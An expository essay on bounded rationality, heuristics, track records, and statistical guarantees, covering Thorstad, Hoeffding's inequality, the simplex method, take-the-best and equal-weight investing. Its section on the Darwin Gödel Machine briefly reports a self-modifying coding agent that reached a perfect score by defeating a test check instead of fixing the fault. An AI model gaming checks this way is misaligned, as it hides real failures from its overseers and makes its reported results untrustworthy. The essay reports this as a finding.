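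Thorstad proposes judging the booking, the way of choosing, and the way of choosing how to choose separately, each by whether it was the best available. The effort of searching counts against a way of choosing, but it doesn't make one room better than another. So the traveller chose in a sensible way but booked the wrong room. This seems the most natural description of the case, because it explains why the traveller would change the booking and still book the next trip in the same way.

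It also means that the saver doesn't have to solve all the levels together. According to Thorstad, each level is a separate problem, and the saver probably faces only the first few, because people can't really act on reasons at higher ones. If someone did face a twelfth level, the best response might be to do nothing, since thinking about it would take effort and be unreliable. The saver also doesn't need an elaborate theory of their own thinking. People may choose between ways of thinking largely by feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

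### The price of the ball

Thorstad uses a puzzle to argue that an action or belief isn't rational just because a rational procedure produced it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, because they treat "$1.00 more than the ball" as if it meant "$1.00". The right answer is 5 cents, since if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

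People who answer 10 cents seem to monitor their own reasoning, though psychologists once thought they didn't. People take longer and feel less confident on puzzles like this than on versions with no tempting wrong answer. They also tend to avoid the mistake when the numbers are different. Thorstad concludes that their control over their own thinking may be perfectly rational. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a good policy will sometimes lead to a wrong one. Yet the belief that the ball costs 10 cents still seems irrational, and on the inheritance view it can't be if the policy behind it was rational. Slote's view does no better, because nobody who sees the mistake defends 10 cents as good enough.

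The example is less decisive than Thorstad suggests. If people sense that something is wrong and could check in seconds by adding two prices, not checking may itself be a mistake. In that case, the answer is irrational because they controlled their reasoning poorly. A wrong answer that would take an hour to detect would be a better example.

The courier's 84 km route is a harder case for Thorstad. The traveller saw the better room and rejected it, but the courier never saw the 75 km route, although the distances on the phone imply that it is shorter. Whether driving the 84 km is irrational depends on whether the courier's evidence includes everything that follows from those distances. If it does, nearly every long delivery round is irrational, however well the courier plans.

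### Having reasons and being able to give them

Judging the levels separately stops the regress only if a method can be rational before anyone has shown that it is. Reliabilists think it can, because they hold that a way of forming beliefs is justified if it reliably leads to the truth. On this view, the courier with twenty years on the same streets can be justified in trusting a feel for them, because that feel is reliable whether or not anyone has proved it. Thorstad credits reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman for his own point that a single good result may be luck.

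Their opponents, often called internalists, think that a justified person needs reasons they could become aware of by reflection. Two couriers might use the same excellent route-planning app. One has compared its routes with a colleague's for a month, while the other chose it for its blue icon. The app is equally reliable for both, but only the courier who compared routes seems justified in relying on it. A reliabilist can reasonably reply that we should judge the second courier's method of choosing apps by their icons, which is unreliable. But this moves the question from the app to how the courier chose it. The reliabilist then has to say how many levels of choice to examine, and presumably has to stop at some habit that works but that the courier never chose.

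Internalists face a worse regress if they require a defence at every level. The courier would need an argument that a month of comparisons is a good test, then an argument for that way of judging tests, and so on. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a similar objection in 1949 to the idea that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it, since the planning would then need planning too. Mongin points out that an infinite regress doesn't refute a theory by itself, but this one requires the courier to actually have an argument at every level, and nobody has time for infinitely many. A milder requirement is that the courier have some evidence for the method, without having to defend the way of weighing that evidence. The courier who compared routes meets this requirement, unlike the one who liked the icon.

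### What an ideal adviser would recommend

In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan (2021) argues that heuristics can meet an ordinary standard of accuracy. People can choose only between a heuristic and their own flawed attempt at perfect reasoning, and the heuristic is often more accurate. He concludes that, because accuracy matters most in these cases, using the heuristic is often the most rational thing people can do. He calls this a "local rational maximum", meaning that a perfect reasoner would do better, but people who tried to reason like one would do worse.

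He imagines an adviser who reasons perfectly and also knows what you can and can't do. The adviser wouldn't tell you to copy a perfect reasoner. If you are comparing three government policies, for example, the adviser might tell you to consider four important reasons and ignore the rest, because you would get lost in the full list.

Someone might object that doing one's best isn't much of an achievement. A host who can't tell petrol from gin and serves a guest petrol has an excuse, but hasn't achieved anything. Karlan answers that good heuristics are also fairly accurate by an objective standard. So even the best available heuristic may give its user only an excuse if it is inaccurate. He also accepts that heuristics depend on familiar surroundings, while valid deduction from true premises leads to true conclusions anywhere.

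The evidence for Karlan's main premise varies in quality. He is cautious about the recognition heuristic, which picks the option one has heard of, for example when guessing whether Munich or Dortmund is larger. He treats it as a rational way to guess, not a way to form beliefs, and notes that its reported success in picking shares has failed to replicate. He relies more on an economic model by Xavier Gabaix in which people consider only a few important variables, partly because it predicts people's choices well. But a model can do that even when the choices are bad. Karlan also concludes that human reasoning is about as rational as its limits allow. Krueger and colleagues' later experiment with gambles, in which people did much worse than the model, suggests that this is too generous.

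The argument also applies less well to a courier whose phone can run an exact procedure reliably. And it doesn't settle the dispute about accessible reasons. The adviser knows which method suits the courier, but the courier may not, so the adviser's approval shows that the method is good without giving the courier a reason to think so.

### The best available inquiry

Thorstad develops his account further in his 2024 book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. He counts a step in an inquiry, such as looking something up, using a heuristic or stopping, as rational only if it does the most good of the available options and the person takes it in response to reasons they have. He assesses those reasons by the person's total evidence, not by all the facts. The courier who liked the blue icon therefore fails the test despite having a good app. The experienced courier presumably passes, because twenty years on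 the streets are part of the evidence, even if the courier can't put that evidence into words.

Thorstad's *Inquiry under bounds*, a summary on The Brains Blog, gives his arguments for the account. A theory for limited reasoners should explain how to trade one use of time against another, and should recommend more thought when more is at stake. It should also explain why some quick generalisations are worse than others. Thorstad might defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but he wouldn't defend someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary, because that assumption risks much more harm.

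He also argues that the account explains why some apparent errors are rational. People asked when George Washington was born may start from 1776 and adjust until they reach a plausible year. Their answers will tend to be too close to 1776, but usually not by much, and adjusting further would take more effort. He argues that the account can also be used to determine how many of the consequences of their knowledge people should work out. His model is chess, where the rules determine all the consequences but nobody can compute them all. The case of the courier's unseen 75 km route requires this kind of account.

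In a Syndicate symposium on the book, Z Quanbeck argues that this standard is too demanding to defend ordinary thinking. Judged by everything that matters, people should probably spend far less time on celebrity gossip and more on how to help others. Most inquiries don't do the most good available, so most are irrational by this standard, however cleverly people conduct them. Quanbeck suggests also recognising other standards, under which an inquiry can be rational as a way of reaching the truth or the person's own goals, even if it wasn't worth starting.

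Thorstad replies that any theory that tells people to do what they have most reason to do is hard to follow, and that an inquiry can be good, or even fairly rational, without being the best. He also thinks that extra standards would demand more sacrifices. A standard concerned only with learning might require him to read philosophy while brushing his teeth. But Quanbeck wanted to give people credit for thinking well, not to add to their duties, so this reply doesn't quite meet the point. We can give that credit by comparing a method only with other ways of doing the same task. For example, the nearest-place rule may be the best available way to plan a delivery round, even if the courier shouldn't be doing the round at all.

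Alexandra Peláez raises the related objection that inquiry has its own standards. Someone may waste a month on a conspiracy theory and still investigate it well, by using reliable sources and weighing the counterevidence. Thorstad answers that he can accept this, because an inquiry can be good of its kind without being one that anybody should carry out.

Jeremy Shipley discusses what a person may believe after stopping an inquiry. As he reads Thorstad's discussion, Simon holds that a belief is rational if it comes from a rational inquiry, even one that stopped early to save effort. Shipley prefers to say that only evidence can justify a belief, although practical considerations may affect how much evidence is enough. Thorstad considers this compatible with his own account, which leaves open what makes beliefs rational. It is safest for the courier to treat stopping and believing separately,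 because a good reason to stop searching is not a reason to believe that no shorter route exists.

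## What a track record can and cannot show

A courier who spends a month comparing an app's routes with a colleague's has some evidence that the app is good. The comparison gives the app a track record, meaning measured results on past or test cases. Statisticians can say fairly precisely how much such a record supports if the cases meet certain conditions.

### What 738 mornings support

Suppose the courier counts a morning as a success if the round is finished by noon, and the nearest-place rule succeeds on 664 of 738 mornings, or 90%. The rule's true success rate, meaning its long-run rate on mornings of this kind, may be higher or lower. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how likely a large gap is. If the n cases are independent draws from one source, p is the true rate and p̂ the measured one, then

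$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With n = 738 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is just under 0.05. The courier can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is between 85% and 95%. (The 95% describes the testing procedure. A courier who repeated the whole test many times would get a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.)

If the rule never fails in the test, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit on its failure rate. A rule that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of succeeding 300 times in a row. So after 300 successes and no failures, the courier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n successes and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

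| Independent cases | Margin on the success rate, in percentage points | Limit on the failure rate if there were no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±43 | 26% |
| 60 | ±18 | 4.9% |
| 200 | ±10 | 1.5% |
| 300 | ±8 | 1.0% |
| 738 | ±5 | 0.4% |
| 18,445 | ±1 | 0.02% |

The courier doesn't need to know why the rule works, and neither calculation uses the number of possible rounds. But the conclusion covers only the rule's average performance, by this measure, on cases drawn the same way. Christofides' guarantee covers every round that meets its assumptions, including one designed to make the method perform badly. A rule with a 90% success rate could still fail every time there are more than 70 addresses. If it does, a courier who knows this and has 75 addresses shouldn't expect a 90% chance of success.

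The cases also have to be independent, and successive mornings often aren't. If the addresses barely change during a five-day week, 738 mornings provide little more evidence than 148 independent tests, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 11.

We can show that one method is better than another without knowing the best one. Suppose the phone plans ten past rounds with both the nearest-place rule and a rival, and the rival's route is shorter every time. If each method were equally likely to win each round, the chance of the rival winning all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The courier therefore has good evidence that the rival usually gives shorter routes, even without knowing the shortest route for any of them.

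A method that wins more often may still produce longer routes on average, since it could win by a little and lose by a lot. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages when the results have a known range. If the two routes never differ by more than 10 km, 738 rounds are enough to estimate the average difference to within 1 km.

### Choosing a method from samples

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice called the general task the algorithm selection problem. It involves a collection of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. Each problem x has some observable features f(x), such as the number of addresses. The task is to find a rule S that uses these features to pick an algorithm S(f(x)) that performs well on x.

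A selection rule is useful because different methods often do well on different problems. Suppose the courier has a bag that holds 10 kg and wants to carry the most valuable load. One heuristic packs the most valuable parcels first, and another packs those with the highest value per kilogram first. If the parcels are a 10 kg one worth £10 and ten 1 kg ones worth £3 each, the first heuristic carries £10 worth and the second £30. If the only small parcel is a 1 kg one worth £2, the first still carries £10 worth, but the second carries only £2 because the big parcel no longer fits.

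Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, analysed the obvious way of choosing, which is to try every method on sample cases and take the one with the best average. Suppose the performance measure has a range of H, and the number of independent samples m satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ c\Big(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\Big(d+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

Here c is a fixed constant and d measures how varied the set of methods is, so a more varied set requires more samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen method's true average is within 2ε of the best method's in the set. The error doubles for the same reason as with the mail sorter. Gupta and Roughgarden also proved that d is small for many families of simple heuristics, including some infinite ones.

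The guarantee covers only how the winner compares with the other methods in the set. If all of them are bad, the courier will learn which is least bad. The guarantee also holds only for future cases from the same source as the samples, and it can be hard to establish that they come from the same source.

One of their examples is an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission was running in 2016. The commission was buying back broadcasting licences from television stations so it could sell the frequencies for wireless broadband, and expected to raise over $20 billion. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. A heuristic set the order in which stations left the buyback and kept their licences, favouring valuable stations and penalising those that interfered with many others.

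The auction's designers chose among many ways to combine those two criteria by trial and error, using invented cases that they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theorem justifies this after the fact, as long as the family of heuristics is simple enough. The theorem does justify using the heuristic that did best on the invented cases for more cases like them. But the claim that the real auction resembled those cases still rests on the designers' judgement, and good average performance is less reassuring for an auction that takes place once.

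A selector can also choose separately for each problem, as Rice proposed. SATzilla, a program for deciding whether a logical formula can be true, contained seven leading solvers whose running times varied widely between formulas. Its developers used past runs to predict each solver's time from features of the formula, and SATzilla ran the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won many medals at a 2007 competition. The features have to be quicker to compute than the answer, or there would be no point in predicting.

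Samples and a proof together sometimes give a stronger result. Gupta and Roughgarden describe a sorting algorithm by Nir Ailon and colleagues that adapts to the lists it receives. If the lists come from the same source and their entries vary independently of one another, after a reasonable number of lists the algorithm's average running time is within a constant factor of the best any algorithm could achieve on lists from that source. The guarantee still depends on future lists coming from the same source.

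### Why the simplex method puzzled mathematicians

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 for linear programming, the problem of making a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The Held–Karp relaxation in the courier's problem is a linear program. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives a small example, in which a furniture company makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs a month, and its profit is proportional to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. The company can make at most 50 items in all and at most 20 armoires, and it has limited wood for chairs.

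The possible plans form a solid shape with flat sides, and at least one corner is always a best plan. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. Here it might start by making nothing, move to 20 armoires for a profit of 60, and then add 30 beds for a profit of 120. No edge from that corner leads to a higher profit, which proves, for this kind of problem, that the plan is the best. With a precaution against repeating the same steps forever, the simplex method is therefore exact, and a track record was needed only to judge its speed.

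The simplex method has an excellent track record. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, note that for as long as people have used it, the number of steps it takes in practice has grown roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Dantzig, who invented the method, found this hard to explain. CWI's *Unlocking the mysteries of the Simplex algorithm* quotes him as calling the method's power "a constant surprise to me" in 1982.

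In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method is extremely slow. A version with two variables illustrates how. Suppose x must be between 0 and 1, y must be between x/4 and 1 − x/4, and the aim is to make y as large as possible. The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1), and y is largest at (0, 1). A method starting at (0, 0) can reach that corner in one step, but if it moves to (1, ¼) first, it visits all four corners to get there.

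With d variables the shape has 2ᵈ corners, and some path climbs through all of them. With 50 variables, following that path at a million steps a second would take about 36 years. Whether the method takes this path depends on its pivot rule, which chooses the edge to follow. Mathematicians have since found exponentially slow examples for almost every major pivot rule.

Nobody knows whether some other rule would always make the simplex method fast. *An Unconditional Lower Bound for the Active-Set Method in Almost-Linear Programming* (2025) proves that no rule is always fast for the active-set method, which is the same as the simplex method when the objective is linear. The proof applies to objectives that are very slightly curved and doesn't extend to linear ones.

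Someone who insisted on proof could have switched to the ellipsoid method in 1979. It has the guarantee of speed that the simplex method lacks, but it is much slower in practice. Users who relied on the simplex method's record made the better choice. (Later interior-point methods have both a guarantee and a good record, but the simplex method is still an essential part of linear-programming software.)

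### How far theory now explains the record

Mathematicians first tried to explain the record by studying random linear programs. In the 1970s and 1980s, they proved that the method is fast on average for such programs, but real linear programs are highly structured and look nothing like random ones.

Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describe a compromise that they had first presented in 2001. An adversary picks the worst possible problem, and then small random noise changes its numbers. The smoothed running time is

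$$\max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[T(A+\sigma G)\big]$$

where A is the adversary's problem, G is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and T is the running time. If this is small, slow problems must be so delicate that a slight disturbance usually destroys them. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method's smoothed time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ.

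However, the exponents were very large. For d variables and n constraints, their bound was of the order of σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. With only 100 constraints, n⁸⁶ is 10¹⁷². The bound showed that the running time doesn't grow exponentially, but it was too large to predict actual running times.

Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies this bound by 10, instead of 10⁶⁰ as before. They also proved that no pivot rule could make the number of steps depend much less on the noise. The computer scientist Heiko Röglin told Quanta Magazine that this was the first really convincing explanation of the method's speed in practice. Huiberts was more reserved, because the goal is a bound that grows in proportion to the number of limits, as running times seem to do in practice.

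Six months after their result, Bach and Huiberts joined two other mathematicians in arguing that smoothed analysis is an incomplete explanation, however good its bounds are (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*). They point out that fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most real linear programs are non-zero, while smoothed analysis adds noise that makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero coefficients, some of Klee and Minty's problems stay exponentially slow under a well-known pivot rule.

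The theory also predicts that noisier data should make the method faster, whereas software manuals advise users to enter data as precisely as possible. Even a little noise can change the problem substantially. In one benchmark problem, changing the coefficients of a single limit by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution break that limit by 150% on average. Knowing that the method is fast on the disturbed problem is then little help to someone who needs the original solved.

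So the four researchers started from the software. They read the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two more, and talked to developers. They found that every major solver slightly shifts the limits or the objective at random and accepts tiny errors, commonly of about one in a million, and that users should choose their units so that the numbers are neither huge nor tiny. They then proved that a simplex method with these features takes, apart from logarithmic factors, a number of steps of the order of

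$$d^{1.5}\sqrt{M/\tau}$$

where τ is the error it accepts in the limits and M measures the width of the set of possible solutions. They estimated M for two collections of benchmark problems. In one, it was mostly below a modest limit, and in the other it was often larger but seldom above a million.

Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this still isn't a complete explanation. Their version uses a pivot rule that solvers rarely use, and it assumes exact arithmetic. The bound grows faster than the number of steps does in practice. It also suggests that accepting errors 100 times larger could make the method up to ten times faster, but they know of no reports of such a large effect.

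This theory is probably most useful for new applications. Bach and colleagues mention that users worry the method will be slow on new kinds of problems. A record from airline schedules is weak evidence about hospital rotas, but someone with a new problem can check whether it is well scaled and whether the solver makes small random shifts. Those checks are a better reason for confidence than hoping the new problems resemble the old ones. But the proof is about a version that solvers don't run, so the main reason to trust real software is still that it has been fast for decades.

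### A self-improving program that uses tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its own code only after proving the change useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool may confuse the language model in a coding program, even if adding it seems certain to help.

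Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but any of them can be.
2. Have that agent examine the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature and edit its own code to add it.
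3. Test the new version on coding tasks.
4. Keep it in the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The language model stays the same, so the improvements come from better tools and ways of working. One successful change let the agent replace a particular piece of text in a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

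Each version of the agent was first tested on 10 tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench. Those that passed were tested on another 50, and the strongest on 140 more. This saves a lot of computing, since even a rough test can identify a very bad agent, but the scores are imprecise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score on 60 tasks has a margin of error of 18 percentage points either way, and a score on 200 tasks still has a margin of 10.

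After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain isn't surprising, because an agent that scores highest among many on 50 tasks was probably a little lucky as well as good.

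The archive seems to have helped. The line of versions leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. A comparison system that always edited its latest version did worse on both benchmarks, as did one in which the original agent made all the edits. The second result is some evidence that the agents became better at improving agents. But a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so measuring how much the results vary between runs would take a long time.

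Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to new conditions. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the original's 20.0%. With only a few hundred tasks, that gain could easily be chance. The researchers take these results as evidence of general skill. The first two support this fairly well, but the third barely does.

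Zhang and colleagues report that in a separate experiment, one version got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault the check was supposed to detect.

Later systems have tried to use better evidence to decide which versions to develop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This is closer to the original Gödel machine's goal, since a change can be worthwhile for the later improvements it makes possible. However, measuring the descendants' performance takes more tests.

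### When the tests are faulty

The main result for the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Each task gives an agent a real report of a bug or missing feature in open-source software, and the agent succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the selection in 2024, which is unusually careful vetting for a benchmark.

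It still contained many faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One task's tests looked for a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
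- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for its model, so faults are probably less common in the rest. But once the best models were solving about 80% of the tasks, many of their remaining failures may have been correct repairs that the tests rejected.

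The models' training data must also have included some of the tasks, because every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for certain tasks. One model passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

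The standard way to avoid testing a method on cases it has already seen is to hold back some of the data for testing. Programs that choose a learning method automatically usually do this, training each candidate on the rest. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that testing on the held-back data gives an unbiased estimate of how often the candidate will be wrong on new data. This works only if the test data stay unseen, which is hard to ensure when the tasks come from public websites that models also train on.

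After the audit, a score of 50% is no longer a reliable estimate of how often an agent can repair real software. But memorised answers can't easily explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because its first and last versions used the same language model on the same benchmark. They may explain part of the rise, if better tools helped the model to use what it had memorised. The improvement on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues thought less likely to be in the training data, makes it more plausible that the agent really got better.

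A courier can also choose a bad measure. A courier who judges an app by the length of its routes may prefer one that repeatedly sends the van into school traffic at half past eight. Measuring route length on more mornings would only increase the courier's confidence in a poor choice.

### New conditions and rare disasters

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and the test results cannot confirm this. A rule that finished the round by noon on 90% of mornings in one town may do much worse in a city full of one-way streets. The courier can test the rule again there, and thirty new rounds give a margin of error of 25 points, which is enough to detect a large drop in the success rate but not a slight one. If the courier knows why the rule worked before, they can also check whether those reasons still apply.

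Rare disasters are harder to rule out from a track record. Suppose the courier carries medicine that spoils if the route is more than twice as long as necessary, and each spoiled delivery costs £5,000. After 300 mornings with no spoiled medicine, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would cost £50 a morning on average. If the heuristic saves £1 a morning compared with a safer method, it is worth using only if it fails less than once in 5,000 mornings. To be 95% confident of that, the courier would need about 15,000 mornings without a failure, or 41 years of daily rounds.

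A proof can be much more useful here. If the distances meet the proof's assumptions, Christofides' method never gives a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The courier can run both this method and the heuristic on the phone, then drive the shorter route. The proof ensures that the medicine never spoils because of a bad route. Running both takes a little more computing but no extra years of testing.

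### If every problem were equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to threaten track records altogether. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready considered methods that search a finite set of options for one with a good value, without looking at any option twice. Let f be a function that gives each option one of finitely many values. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of values y₁, …, y_m that a search might turn up in its first m looks,

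$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,a_1)=\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,a_2)$$

The sums run over every possible function f. So if all functions are equally likely, every method has the same chance of finding good values, and a method that beats another on some problems must lose by as much on the rest.

Suppose the courier has three possible routes, each either under 90 km or not, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If the first two routes turn out to be too long, the third is still equally likely to be short or long. The routes already checked are no evidence about the rest, so no order of checking is better than another. When all combinations are equally likely, even a thousand successes would be no evidence about the next case. Wolpert proved similar results about learning from examples.

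The usual reply is that real problems aren't spread evenly over all possible functions. Describing a typical function would require listing a separate, unrelated length for every possible round trip, whereas the lengths of the courier's trips can all be calculated from 1,770 distances. Two trips that share 58 of their 60 legs usually have similar lengths, so it is sensible to search by making small changes to a good trip. This method would do no better than picking trips at random on most of the functions the theorem covers, but the courier will never meet those functions.

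This reply is right, but problems can have some structure without having the structure a particular method needs. The nearest-place rule and Concorde both exploit the fact that lengths are sums of distances, but Concorde does it much better. To find out which methods suit the courier's rounds, someone has to test them or analyse the rounds.

A courier who relies on the tests also has to assume that tomorrow's rounds will be like the ones tested. More testing can't establish this without making the same assumption again, which is Hume's problem of induction. But relying only on proved methods wouldn't avoid the problem, because the courier would still have to trust that the phone will run them tomorrow as it did today.

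## When a simple rule predicts better than a full calculation

The courier's phone stores the distance between every two places on the round. Searching those distances for longer can't make the best route found any worse, so the only reason to use the nearest-place rule is to save time and effort. But when the courier plans around something uncertain, such as how long each stop will take tomorrow, a rule that ignores part of the records may predict better than a calculation that uses all of them, even if the calculation takes no time or effort.

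### Being wrong on average and still winning

Suppose the courier wants to predict how many minutes a stop in Mill Lane will take. A full model estimates each street separately, so it averages the four recorded visits to Mill Lane. A simple rule ignores the street and uses the average of 36 visits to the rest of the town. Visit times on the same street have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, or a variance of 36. Stops in Mill Lane also take 2 minutes longer on average than stops elsewhere, but the courier doesn't know this.

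Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-f\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)+\sigma^2$$

Here y is the time the stop actually takes, ŷ is the prediction and f is the true average for Mill Lane. The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the average prediction would be from f if the courier could collect a new set of records many times. The variance, Var(ŷ), measures how much the predictions would differ from one set of records to the next. The noise, σ², is the variation between individual visits, which no method can predict.

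| | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (4 visits to Mill Lane) | 0 | 36/4 = 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Simple rule (36 visits elsewhere) | 2² = 4 | 36/36 = 1 | 36 | 41 |

The rule predicts better even though it is biased and the full model isn't. Its advantage shrinks as records accumulate. After eight visits to Mill Lane, the full model's variance falls to 4.5, and the full model predicts better.

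A model can also predict badly because it is too flexible. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to London's temperatures on random samples of 30 days in 2000. The more bends they allowed a curve, the more closely it matched the 30 days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days, because the more flexible curves also fitted chance variation in the sample, which is called overfitting. In an artificial example where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, curves of degree 2 predicted better than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curves could match the pattern exactly.

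### Take-the-best and tallying

In many tests of simple rules, the reasoner compares two options, such as judging which of two cities has more people. The reasoner has several yes-or-no cues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a top-league football team. A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which it points to the correct option, counting only pairs whose options differ on that cue.

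Take-the-best works as follows:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

Tallying gives every cue the same weight, counts how many favour each option, and chooses the option with more. Suppose neither city is a capital, the first has a football team, and the second has a university and a fast rail link. If the football team is the most valid of the remaining cues, take-the-best chooses the first city, while tallying chooses the second because two cues favour it and only one favours the first.

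Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, gives each cue its own weight, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on the known cases. It also allows for overlap between cues, so if nearly every city with a football team also has a university, it doesn't count the two as independent signs of size.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a comparison of these methods on 20 data sets. The tasks included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They first measured how well each method fitted cases it had learned from, then how well it predicted new ones. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

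| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new cases, compared with four each for take-the-best and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that experienced decision theorists, when asked to guess the result, usually said take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. Ignoring information isn't enough by itself to predict well, because looking at cues in random order (the last row of the table) used slightly fewer cues than take-the-best but was clearly less accurate.

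The contest also favored take-the-best more than the averages suggest. *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Collins's review of the book that reported the contest, points out that regression had to use yes-or-no versions of numerical cues. When regression could use the numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Only two of the data sets had more than 100 cases, and many had between 10 and 30. In a later round, Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three points.

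It is less clear how the lead changes with more data. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods at ranking cities by population. Take-the-best did at least as well as the others when the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they were trained on more. However, some of the test cities were also in the training data, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the test on new cities only, take-the-best won at every sample size. But in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love found that on house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100.

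### Dividing money equally

An investor with N assets can put 1/N of the money into each. Since the 1950s, economists have recommended a more complex method, which is to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the best balance of return and risk. *Optimal versus naive diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models of this kind on seven data sets. None was consistently better than equal division in its return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would value as much as the risky portfolio, or the amount of trading it required.

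An example from *1/N* (2006), a draft of the study, shows how the calculation goes wrong. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% and the same risk, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Suppose the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The formula then sets the holdings in proportion to

$$9-0.99\times 8=1.08\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8-0.99\times 9=-0.91$$

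These add up to 0.17, so the investor should hold 1.08/0.17, or 635%, of their wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed shares. This enormous bet results from an error of one percentage point. Dividing the money equally requires no estimates, so estimation errors can't affect it.

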